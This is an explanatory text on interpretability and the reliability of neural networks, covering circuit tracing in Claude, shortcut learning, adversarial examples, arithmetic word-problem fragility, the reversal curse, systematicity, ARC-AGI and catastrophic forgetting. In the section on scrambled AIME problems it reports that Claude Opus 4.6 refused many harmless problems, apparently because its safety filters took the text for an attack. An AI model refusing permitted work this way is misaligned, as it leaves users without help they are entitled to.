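Large language models are harder to study because most of their neurons respond to many unrelated things. Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute network to reproduce the model's calculations with units that are rarely active and usually easy to label. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active unit contributed to later ones and drew a diagram of the strongest connections. The substitute only approximates the original model, so they checked their conclusions by intervening in the original.

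One prompt was "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Units for Dallas activated units for Texas, and these combined with units for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used an intermediate step it never wrote down. Queloz and Beckmann note that the model also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so it combined the two-step inference with a simple association.

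The same method revealed how the model made a medical inference. Researchers described a woman in the thirtieth week of pregnancy with high blood pressure and pain in her upper right abdomen, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested disturbed vision. The symptoms in the prompt had activated a pattern for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which in turn activated patterns for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia pattern, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits another possible diagnosis, gallbladder or bile duct disease.

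Claude also planned rhymes. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it had "rabbit" and "habit" active as candidates for the rhyme before it wrote the first word of the next line. Suppressing "rabbit" led it to write a different line that ended in "habit". The model produces one token at a time, but it can plan beyond the next one.

### A shared workspace

Gurnee and colleagues found unspoken words like these throughout the middle layers of newer Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activity affects the model's chance of writing each token, now or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gives each token its own direction in the layer's activity. When a token's direction is strongly active, the model is ready to use that token, even if it never writes it.

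For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed a pattern for "spider". When the researchers swapped that pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers. If the spider pattern had affected the answer only because it contained some of the pattern for 8, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. Across 50 two-step questions, random swaps of this kind changed Sonnet 4.5's answer to the predicted one 70% of the time.

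A model can use the same internal pattern for many purposes. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to fit China. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 cases, or in 101 at double strength. They worked least well for number words.

The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest word patterns at each point in the text, except those for words Claude was about to write. Claude could still judge the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but under the strongest suppression it failed nearly all the two-step questions. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell less when it wrote out its working, which fits the view that a model can store intermediate results in its written steps instead.

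The name comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the model's word patterns with the small part of brain activity that people can describe and control. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Anthropic invited outside comments, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, and their colleagues see close parallels but stress a major difference, that the brain keeps a thought going through feedback between regions. In the same collection, Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with published weights. This outside check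 matters because the main results come from a company studying its own models.

### Several mechanisms for one answer

Other studies of large models have found much less tidy arrangements. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3 does arithmetic with a large collection of narrow rules. A neuron might become active only for certain numbers in the question, and then make answers between 150 and 180 more likely, or answers with a particular last digit. No single rule gives the answer, but together they usually make the right one most likely.

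Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a similar way. One set of connections estimates that the answer is about 92, another finds that it ends in 5, and 95 is the number that fits both. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of adding the ones and carrying, so its explanation again doesn't match the process.

Nikankin's rules and Feucht's circles may partly describe the same thing, since a rule about last digits amounts to a position on a circle with ten places. A mechanism that looks general as a whole can look like a collection of narrow rules when someone studies it one neuron at a time. Still, a general method should work for any numbers of a manageable size, whereas narrow rules should fail on problems where too few of them apply.

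Queloz and Beckmann think this mixture is typical of language models. They compare a model to a jury with new members every day, who leave notes of varying quality on a shared table until the last group has to give a verdict. In one study they cite, researchers searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could do a task with all the others switched off. They repeated the search twenty times, penalising connections they had already used, and found several sets with little overlap. So the model contains more than one mechanism that can do the task, though a set that works in isolation may do little when the whole model is running.

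A model can also have mechanisms that do a task correctly and still fail because other mechanisms interfere with them. Researchers found a part of one model that correctly judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises, but other parts responded to whether the statements were believable, so the model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits. In a study of matching brackets, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

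Good performance can be equally misleading. GPT-2 learned to distinguish favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, apparently quite well, but it relied partly on the names of actors who had appeared mostly in one kind of review. Changing the name often reversed its classification. So even when researchers find a good mechanism in a model, a given answer may depend on something else. They may also find a crude mechanism that works alongside a better one, as when Claude's rough estimate of 92 contributed to a correct calculation.

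### Which kind of pattern matching

When people say a network is doing "mere pattern matching," they sometimes mean only that its output depends on patterns in its input. That is true of every network described here, including the one that adds by rotation. It can't count against understanding, because it is also true of any person who answers a question by reading it.

A much stronger version, that a model retrieves stored fragments or tallies which words follow which, is false as a general account. Beckmann and Queloz compare this picture to the philosopher Ned Block's imagined machine that converses by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Othello-GPT instead kept a record of the board and used it to choose moves, and Claude arrived at the answer "Austin" partly by first identifying Texas. These cases also refute the third premise of the argument from training if X is an internal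 model that the system uses, because some networks that learned from prediction have such a model.

There is good support, though, for a version between these two, in which networks often rely on many local regularities that work in familiar cases but don't add up to a unified grasp of the subject. The arithmetic rules and the actors' names fit that description, and the orbit model probably does too. A large language model can contain both kinds of mechanism, so whether it is "just" matching patterns in this sense depends on the task.

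Researchers haven't explained how networks do most tasks. The most complete explanations concern tiny networks that perform a single task. Lindsey and colleagues reported that circuit tracing gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were mostly short. The word patterns in the shared workspace account for less than 10% of the variation in activity at any layer, and the basic form of the lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token. Keller and Eisenmann judge that explanation methods still fall far short of accounting for everything language models do. When one of today's strongest models gives an answer, researchers usually can't say which of its mechanisms produced it.

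## Failures on altered inputs and new combinations

Researchers who can't see which mechanism produced a network's answer can still test the network by changing an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, or by combining familiar parts in a new way. Networks that did very well on ordinary tests have failed many of these.

Many of these failures occur because training keeps any feature of the input that lowers the loss on the training data, whether or not the feature is relevant to the task.

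### A classifier that learns the background

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels in photographs, and its last unit receives two values. The shape value is +1 if the animal's outline looks like a cow's and −1 if it looks like a camel's. It is right for only 80% of photographs, because many animals are far away or half hidden. The background value is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. In the training data, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. The network calculates

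z = w₁ × shape + w₂ × background

and gives "cow" the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Both weights start at 0, so every photograph gets a probability of 0.5. Each weight's gradient is the error (0.5 − 1 for a cow, 0.5 − 0 for a camel) times the value the weight multiplies. With equal numbers of cows and camels, the gradients average −0.3 for the shape weight and −0.45 for the background weight, so the first step raises the background weight 1.5 times as much. If errors in the two values are independent, the loss is lowest when the shape weight w₁ is about 1.39 and the background weight w₂ is about 2.94. A cow with a perfectly clear outline on a beach then gets a z of about −1.56, and the network gives it a 17% probability of being a cow.

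Whenever the outline and the background suggest different animals, the network's answer follows the background. It gets 95% of new photographs from the same source right, but its accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance, on photographs that show both animals equally often on grass and on sand. A network that used only the outline would score 80% on both tests, but training doesn't favour it because using the background gives a lower loss. The lowest possible average loss on the training photographs is 0.50 with the outline alone, 0.20 with the background alone and 0.16 with both.

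### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a "shortcut" as a rule that works on standard tests but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new, similar images, but when the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original images, since the moons were smaller, and no test with similar images would have distinguished either rule from recognising the shapes.

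Shortcuts can make networks fail outside the laboratory. One network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal marker, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others. Networks that label photographs have also relied heavily on texture, so they have labelled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

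More data doesn't necessarily help, because most cows in a larger collection of photographs may still be on grass. A different network design can help. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network couldn't have used the positions of the stars, because it applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in an image.

Some current models still have this weakness, as the 2026 tests with surprising pictures described earlier showed.

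### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. In a well-known case, a change people couldn't see made a network label a panda as a gibbon. Attackers often find such changes by backpropagation. They keep the weights fixed, calculate how the loss would change with each pixel, and shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss.

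Small changes to an image can have a large effect because they add up across many pixels. An image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each has 3,072 numbers. Suppose a unit multiplies each number by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. If every number with a positive weight goes up by 0.01 and every number with a negative weight goes down by 0.01, the total rises by about 3.07.

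*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the alterations that cause such errors exploit patterns that really do help to classify images. Many researchers had thought that the errors came from noise or from quirks of a particular network. The team altered training photographs so that an ordinary network misclassified them, then gave each one the network's wrong label. To a person, the photographs looked like dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". The team trained new networks on these photographs alone and tested them on normal photographs with correct labels.

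The new networks scored 63.3% when the researchers picked the wrong labels at random. They scored 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label, which made everything a person could see point to the wrong answer. Guessing among the ten classes would score 10%, and ordinary training gave 95.3%. The invisible patterns must therefore carry information about what is in normal photographs, at least in that collection. Different networks can learn the same patterns, which helps explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others.

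Eric Wallace objected that the wrong labels came from a network trained on correct ones, so information could have passed from the first network to the second. Ilyas and colleagues agreed but replied that only the invisible patterns could have carried that information. They also acknowledged that some adversarial examples have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which are weaknesses specific to one set of weights.

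Developers can make networks more resistant by training them on altered images, calculating the loss for the worst small change an attacker could make. This somewhat reduces reliance on fragile patterns, but it can also reduce accuracy on normal images. The problem persists, and the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 found that better knowledge of models' internals had advanced both attacks and defences, with neither clearly ahead.

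### Are the features real?

Buckner suggests in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that some of the features a network responds to in adversarial examples may be real patterns that human senses and minds can't pick up. If so, a network fooled by such examples may still have learned something true about pandas. Many animals see colour differences that are invisible to most people, and nobody doubts that those differences are real. A network that predicts how proteins fold may succeed partly because it tracks patterns too complicated for any biologist to grasp.

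Buckner connects the issue to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", yet people expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution shaped people to notice features that had helped their ancestors make predictions. This gives people some reason to trust the features they find natural, but it doesn't show that other features are useless to science.

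Buckner also suggests that some features are artefacts, which arise from the way an instrument interacts with the world. The pitch of a train's horn seems to fall as the train passes, although the horn doesn't change. This shift misleads listeners who don't know its cause, but those who do can use it to measure the train's speed. Buckner thinks researchers need to learn where a network's features come from before deciding whether to remove or rely on them.

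This reply works much better for some failures than for others. Fur texture depends on the animal, so a network that uses it has learned something about cats, even if it relies on texture too much. The metal marker in an X-ray depends on the hospital, and it stops predicting pneumonia when the hospital changes. Ilyas and colleagues showed that their invisible patterns predict the labels of other photographs in the same collection. The patterns are therefore real, but this result doesn't show that they would still work with a new camera or in another country.

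People can sometimes predict how a network will label adversarial images. In a study by Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone, participants guessed which labels a computer would give such images and did much better than chance. Another group of researchers fooled people with altered images by limiting how long they could look. Some of the features that networks use may therefore be less alien than they first appear.

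### School arithmetic with one detail changed

Language models can rely on accidental features of text as well. GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 school math word problems, and because it is public, a model may have been trained on the test questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and made 50 versions of each. They reported that all 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, though the drop was negligible for some, including GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. They suggested that the models match a problem to similar ones from training instead of reasoning about it.

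Luck could explain another result they found striking, a gap of more than 12 points between one model's best and worst scores on sets of 100 problems. If a model had an 80% chance of solving every problem, luck alone would typically produce a gap of about 18 points among 50 such sets.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined the drop in 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them similar. After accounting for this, half of the remaining changes were no longer significant. For five of the eight models, the difference was not significant under any of four other prompt formats. With only 100 original problems, such a test could easily miss a real but small drop,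 so the other 12 models may also have been affected. Still, the results show that a general conclusion about language models needs better evidence. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports drops on the same problems for every newer model it covers, but chance and larger numbers might also explain those drops.

Mirzadeh and colleagues' other main result, which Długosz and colleagues didn't test, is harder to explain away. Models' accuracy fell by up to 65% when problems included an extra clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but two models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra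 clause generally didn't help.

A year later, *BanglaMATH* (2025) found that irrelevant details in school problems written in Bangla still misled Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.

### Where the error enters

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, studied how an irrelevant clause affects the computation inside Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers. They used problems like this one: Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she earn per day?

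Qu and Gomes tracked the activity at the point just before the model writes its answer. By layer 22, a probe could no longer detect particular words such as "Janet" or "ducks". By layer 36, the model had formed a plan to subtract two quantities from the first and multiply by the price. The numbers appeared at layer 40, and the result, 18, appeared by the last layer.

The same plan can take many forms, so no probe could read it directly. The researchers instead used pairs of problems that differed by one operation. While the model worked on the longer problem, they copied in its activity for the simpler problem's text. Before layer 22, copying carried over the simpler problem's full effect on the probability of the longer problem's answer. By layer 36 it carried over only about a fifth, because the model had already taken its plan from the original text.

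An irrelevant clause caused failures by making the model plan its solution incorrectly. Qu and Gomes found a small set of attention heads (components that each move information between tokens in their own way) that counteracted the mistaken plan. Strengthening these heads corrected 51% of the failures without retraining. Disabling them on problems the model normally solved made its accuracy collapse.

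So in about half of the failures, the model already contained what it needed to ignore the clause, but other influences on the plan were stronger. The other failures may or may not have the same cause. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may work differently.

### Scrambled problems

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues tested more recent models on AIME problems they had rewritten in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the word order, mixed in the words of another problem, or wrote the text back and forth across a grid. The mathematics stayed the same, and they gave the models any rule needed to recover the text. A person with pencil and paper could undo every change.

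GPT-5.4 lost only 3% accuracy on average on the altered problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Some of the open models lost far more, including Qwen3-30B at 47% and Nemotron-7B at 53%. Changes that split words into separate characters were especially harmful, as expected for models that receive text as longer tokens. The direction of the text also mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of one set of problems when the text ran back and forth in rows, but 65% when it ran up and down in columns.

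Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. The refusals are almost no evidence of whether it could have solved the problems. The open models' scores also need careful interpretation, because decoding the text uses tokens and any answer that reached the 32,000-token limit counted as a failure. Still, two leading models held up under changes that caused other models with good scores on the normal problems to fail, so not all networks that learn from text are fragile in this way.

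### The reversal curse

Models can also fail when a question is reversed. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't complete "B is" with "A". GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but had trouble naming her son when given her name.

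Text about celebrities mentions their names far more often than their parents' names, which could explain some of the gap. The researchers therefore also trained models on invented people. As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes, one training sentence stated that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". When later given a description of that director, the model was no more likely to produce her name than a random name.

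The next-token loss makes this less surprising. Training on the sentence raises the probability of the film's title after the director's name, but the loss doesn't reward producing the name after the title, because the name came first. A network that could recall the fact in both directions would have no lower loss on that sentence than one that could recall it only from name to title.

Other training objectives give different results. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, a model that learns to fill in gaps using the text on both sides. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. Adding more ordinary text wouldn't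 completely solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many appear in only one order.

The curse affects facts stored in the weights. If the statement about Daphne Barrington is in the model's input, the model can easily answer who directed the film. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues confirmed this contrast in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). Their models often handled reversals and simple deductions better when the facts were in the input than when the models had been trained on them. So the models can draw the inference, but they lack a way to retrieve the stored fact when a question reverses its order.

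People have a mild version of the same problem. Most can recite the alphabet forwards much faster than backwards, and someone who has practised translating French words into English may struggle in the other direction. But an adult who learns who directed a film can normally do better than guess when asked what that director made.

### The systematicity argument

In their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that if a neural network failed to combine familiar parts freely, the failure would result from its design. People can combine parts this way, since anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know only one of those two sentences, but anyone who speaks the language knows both.

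They explain this by proposing that thoughts have parts, much as sentences do. If a mind forms the thought that John loves Mary by combining symbols for John, Mary and loving according to a general rule, it has everything it needs to think that Mary loves John. In a neural network, one pattern of activity could represent John loving Mary without containing a separate part for John. The network could then have that pattern but lack one for Mary loving John. Training might produce both patterns, but nothing about neural networks in general guarantees that it will.

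Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that neural networks do not explain systematicity unless they implement a system of symbols and rules. In that case, they argue, the symbols and rules explain it, and the network is only the hardware they run on.

Kenneth Aizawa later pointed out that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer could write a rule that allows "John" only before "loves" and "Mary" only after it. To get systematicity, a defender of symbols has to add that the rules are general, and a defender of networks can add that the network has learned something general. Both then need to explain where the generality comes from.

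A transformer's design also supplies some of what Fodor and Pylyshyn found missing. "John" starts with the same vector whether it comes before or after the verb, apart from information about its position, and the same weights process it in both places. But the network still has to learn to keep track of who loves whom. Browning and LeCun report in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* that DALL-E, an early image generator, sometimes produced a pink beagle or a squirrel in a harness when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel.

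### Lake and Baroni's experiments

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned the argument into a test in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They wrote about 20,000 simple commands, such as "walk twice" and "run left", each with the sequence of actions that it calls for. They then trained recurrent networks, which process words one after another, to translate commands into actions. Their results depended almost entirely on how they divided the commands between training and testing:

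| Commands in the test | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 99.8 |
| Those needing longer sequences of actions than any in training | 20.8 |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2 |

In the last test, the networks had learned "jump" as well as "walk", "walk twice", "run twice" and many other combinations. A person who knew these would understand "jump twice" immediately, but the networks almost never responded to it correctly. Their near-perfect score on random commands had depended on each word appearing in many combinations during training.

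In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni reported a network that passed a similar test. They first studied 25 people who learned made-up words from 14 examples. A person might see that "dax" means a red circle and "lug fep" means three blue circles, then have to work out "dax fep". Their answers followed the rules 80.7% of the time.

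Lake and Baroni then trained a small transformer on 100,000 small languages of this type, each with its own rules and word meanings. For each language, the network received a few examples as input and had to work out new phrases. Because the meanings kept changing, it could lower its loss only by learning how to combine whatever words it was given. On new languages, it gave the rule-based answer 82.4% of the time, slightly more often than people did. It also made some typically human mistakes, but they had included such mistakes in its training, so that resemblance isn't independent evidence.

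With this method, the network now made almost no errors on commands with "jump", but it failed on every command that needed a longer sequence of actions than those in training.

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Denny Zhou and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that a version of GPT-3 could solve at least 99% of the long commands in that harder test when given 14 examples of how to split a command into shorter ones and solve those in order. It solved 16% with ordinary step-by-step examples. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) reports that even plain networks learn to recombine familiar parts if they are large enough and their training covers enough of the possible combinations.

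### Does training explain systematicity?

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin raised an objection in 1990 that applies to such results. They argued that people are systematic as a matter of psychological law, so a theory has to show why a mind of the proposed kind would have to be systematic, not just how it could be. Lake and Baroni's network became systematic because they designed its training to make it so. With different training, the same network would have failed, as the earlier ones did.

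This is a good objection if the network is meant as a theory of the human mind, but its force depends on whether human systematicity is built in. Children spend years hearing and producing new combinations of familiar words, and that experience might make them systematic, as training on 100,000 small languages did for the network. Browning and LeCun describe a division between people who think the ability to manipulate symbols must be built in, such as Gary Marcus, and those who think people and machines can learn it. If it can be learned, the right kind of practice is part of the explanation for human systematicity, and the law Fodor relied on describes people with a normal upbringing.

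The objection is much weaker against the claim that a particular network is systematic. A network that correctly handles "Mary loves John" whenever it handles "John loves Mary" has the ability, however it was trained. But its training does affect how far we should expect the ability to extend. If a network learned to combine words because its training covered many combinations, it may fail on kinds of combination that the training left out, such as longer ones.

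### Tests of novelty

In 2019 François Chollet designed ARC, now called ARC-AGI, to measure how well a system handles problems it has never practised, whereas the tests so far all change something familiar. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rules use simple ideas such as counting, symmetry and the movement of objects. The puzzles in the final test are secret.

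For years these puzzles were a standard example of what deep learning couldn't do. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, but by 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 98% on the original version.

The current version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that people could solve all of the games, while the best model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between game and model. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's input during a game. The foundation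 treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

Both scores came from the same model, so much of what held it back with the standard harness was how the harness handled its input. As with the genetics database mentioned at the start, it matters which system a claim is about. The model and OpenAI's harness together can work out nearly all of the games. A critic can fairly object that the harness supplies part of the skill, since keeping track of what has already happened is part of learning a new game.

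These results also show that it was risky to infer a permanent limit from the March scores. They don't settle how general the new ability is, because developers can train a model on similar published games, which makes the secret games less novel to it. Outsiders can't tell how much of this training a model has had. The foundation doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence.

### Three readings of an uneven record

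A network that succeeds on one version of a task and fails on another may lack the relevant competence, have it but not always use it, or have a different competence that happens to give the same answers on the first version. The experiments support different explanations for different failures, but people on both sides of the dispute tend to apply one explanation to all of them.

If a model fails a problem but succeeds after a change that adds no information about the answer, it plausibly had the competence and did not use it. Qu and Gomes restored success with such a change on half of the word problems where an irrelevant clause had caused failure. This explanation becomes less plausible as the help becomes more specific. When Zhou and colleagues showed a model how to split up long commands, they may have supplied part of the method that it lacked.

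When a network has learned a different rule from the one researchers thought it had learned, its errors follow a pattern. The network that classified stars and moons by position gave the answers its rule required, so anyone who knew the rule could predict them. The cat with an elephant's skin is a similar case.

The reversed facts about invented people are the best example here of models lacking something, because the trained models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. But they lacked only the ability to retrieve a fact from one direction, since they could reverse a statement in their input.

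Freeborn calls the overall picture "fractured understanding". He suggests that deep networks often track real patterns, but that their competence is spread over many fragments, each reliable in its own area, instead of following from a few general principles. This fits the mixture of mechanisms that researchers have found inside language models. It also explains why both reactions he describes, amazement at the successes and disbelief at the failures, can be reasonable responses to the same system.

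People often make errors that are just as odd. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told French primary-school pupils that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, and asked how old the captain was. Of the 97 pupils, 76 calculated an answer from these numbers. They presumably knew that the number of animals didn't determine the captain's age, but they had learned to rely on the fact that school problems nearly always have an answer that uses the numbers given. A model that subtracts the small kiwis has probably learned something similar from thousands of problems in which every number matters.

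Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by the smell of the paint, although they seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which rats can barely see.

One mistake of this kind doesn't prove that a system can't reason, since most of those 76 children made one too. It is more informative to compare how people and models respond to help. A single remark is usually enough to correct an adult's mistake about the kiwis, and the adult will then ignore the sizes of apples and pears as well. The models of 2024 often kept making the mistake after eight worked examples. On an ability account of understanding, that difference counts against those models, because it shows how narrow the range of their success was. Newer models have to be tested separately.

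## Frozen weights, forgetting and the amount of data needed

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it may accept in one conversation that it should ignore the size of the kiwis, then make the same mistake in the next. An adult who learns to ignore the size will probably still do so the next day.

Developers freeze the weights partly because continued training tends to go wrong. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, explain that when a network trains on new data as they arrive, the new data usually have either too much effect or too little. To add a lot of new data, developers usually discard the network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. For a large language model, this can cost millions of dollars.

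### How a network loses an old answer

A unit with two weights is enough to show the problem. It outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with no constant and no activation function. It has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 0), and its weights are (1, 0).

The program now trains it only on the input (1, 1), with target 0. The output is 1, so the error is +1, and because both inputs are 1, both gradients are +1. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step changes the weights to (0.5, −0.5). The output for (1, 1) is now 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the loss is zero, but the output for (1, 0) has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

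The weights (1, −1) would give both answers, so the unit had enough capacity for both. It lost the first answer because the loss measured only the error on the second. The weights (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1) give the same error on the second, and gradient descent stopped at (0.5, −0.5), which was nearer to the starting weights.

The order of training caused the forgetting. If the program now alternates between the two examples, the first answer rises to 0.625 after one round and to about 0.97 after ten. Ordinary training avoids the problem by drawing each batch at random from all the data.

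When a neural network learns something new, it can lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, in networks that learned to add 1 to other numbers and then lost the ability to do those sums while learning to add 2.

One common remedy, replay, mixes old examples into the new training, as the alternation did. This requires the original data, which people who continue training someone else's model often don't have. Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In the example, only w₁ matters for the input (1, 0), because w₂ multiplies zero. If the program holds w₁ at 1 and trains w₂ alone, w₂ falls to −1 and both answers are right. In a large network, most weights matter a little for many things, so protecting old abilities also restricts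 new learning.

### Forgetting in large models

Forgetting can be drastic in language models too. *TFGN* (2026) describes a version of Llama with 8 billion weights that was trained on prose, then on Python code, then on mathematics. When later given the beginning of a prose passage, it continued with Python code.

In studies cited by *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), pretraining reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it. The paper also notes that researchers tested most of the older remedies on small networks trained from scratch. Those tests may not predict how well the remedies work on large pretrained models. Still, the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) calls forgetting the central obstacle to continual learning in language models.

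Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different groups of weights during training on new text to find where forgetting happens. They found that forgetting was concentrated in the weights that produce the scores of tokens the new text rarely contains. The next-token loss may be the reason. A token that never occurs in the new text is never the target, so every gradient on its score pushes the score down, as happened to "moon" in the earlier example about the cat.

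Han and colleagues then changed the rule that sets the size of each weight's step. This removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven set-ups where training was stable. Repairing the affected weights after training recovered less than 5%. The models they tested ranged from 160 million to 12 billion weights.

Another approach changes the text that the model learns from. Ordinary training on demonstrations makes a model imitate answers that others wrote and it might never have produced. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a question and an expert's demonstration, while the student receives only the question. The student writes an answer, and at each token, training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. Training therefore corrects the model on text that it already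 tends to write.

In the main test, one model learned to answer chemistry questions, use software tools and answer medical questions, one skill after another. It kept the earlier skills while it learned the later ones, but with ordinary training on demonstrations, its performance on each skill dropped once it started learning the next.

It isn't clear how far this result extends. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a related method balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO did. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that this method forgot more than GRPO when models learned several things in succession, and that it could collapse. They attribute the failures partly to a feedback loop in which the teacher changes along with the student, so an odd habit in the student's text can reinforce itself.

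Learning three skills in succession is an advance over losing each one when the next is learned. But a model that learned from daily use would need to absorb thousands of changes, and these experiments are far too short to show that any method can do so.

### When learning itself gets worse

A network that trains for long enough can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues paired 1,000 classes of photographs to make a long series of equally difficult tasks, such as telling cats from houses. Their networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did no better than a network without hidden layers.

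Many units in networks that have lost plasticity hardly respond to any input. Backpropagation can't revive a ReLU unit whose total is negative for every input, because its gradients are always zero. Dohare and colleagues therefore reset a tiny share of the least-used units to random weights at each step. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn, so the problem isn't inherent in neural networks. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases.

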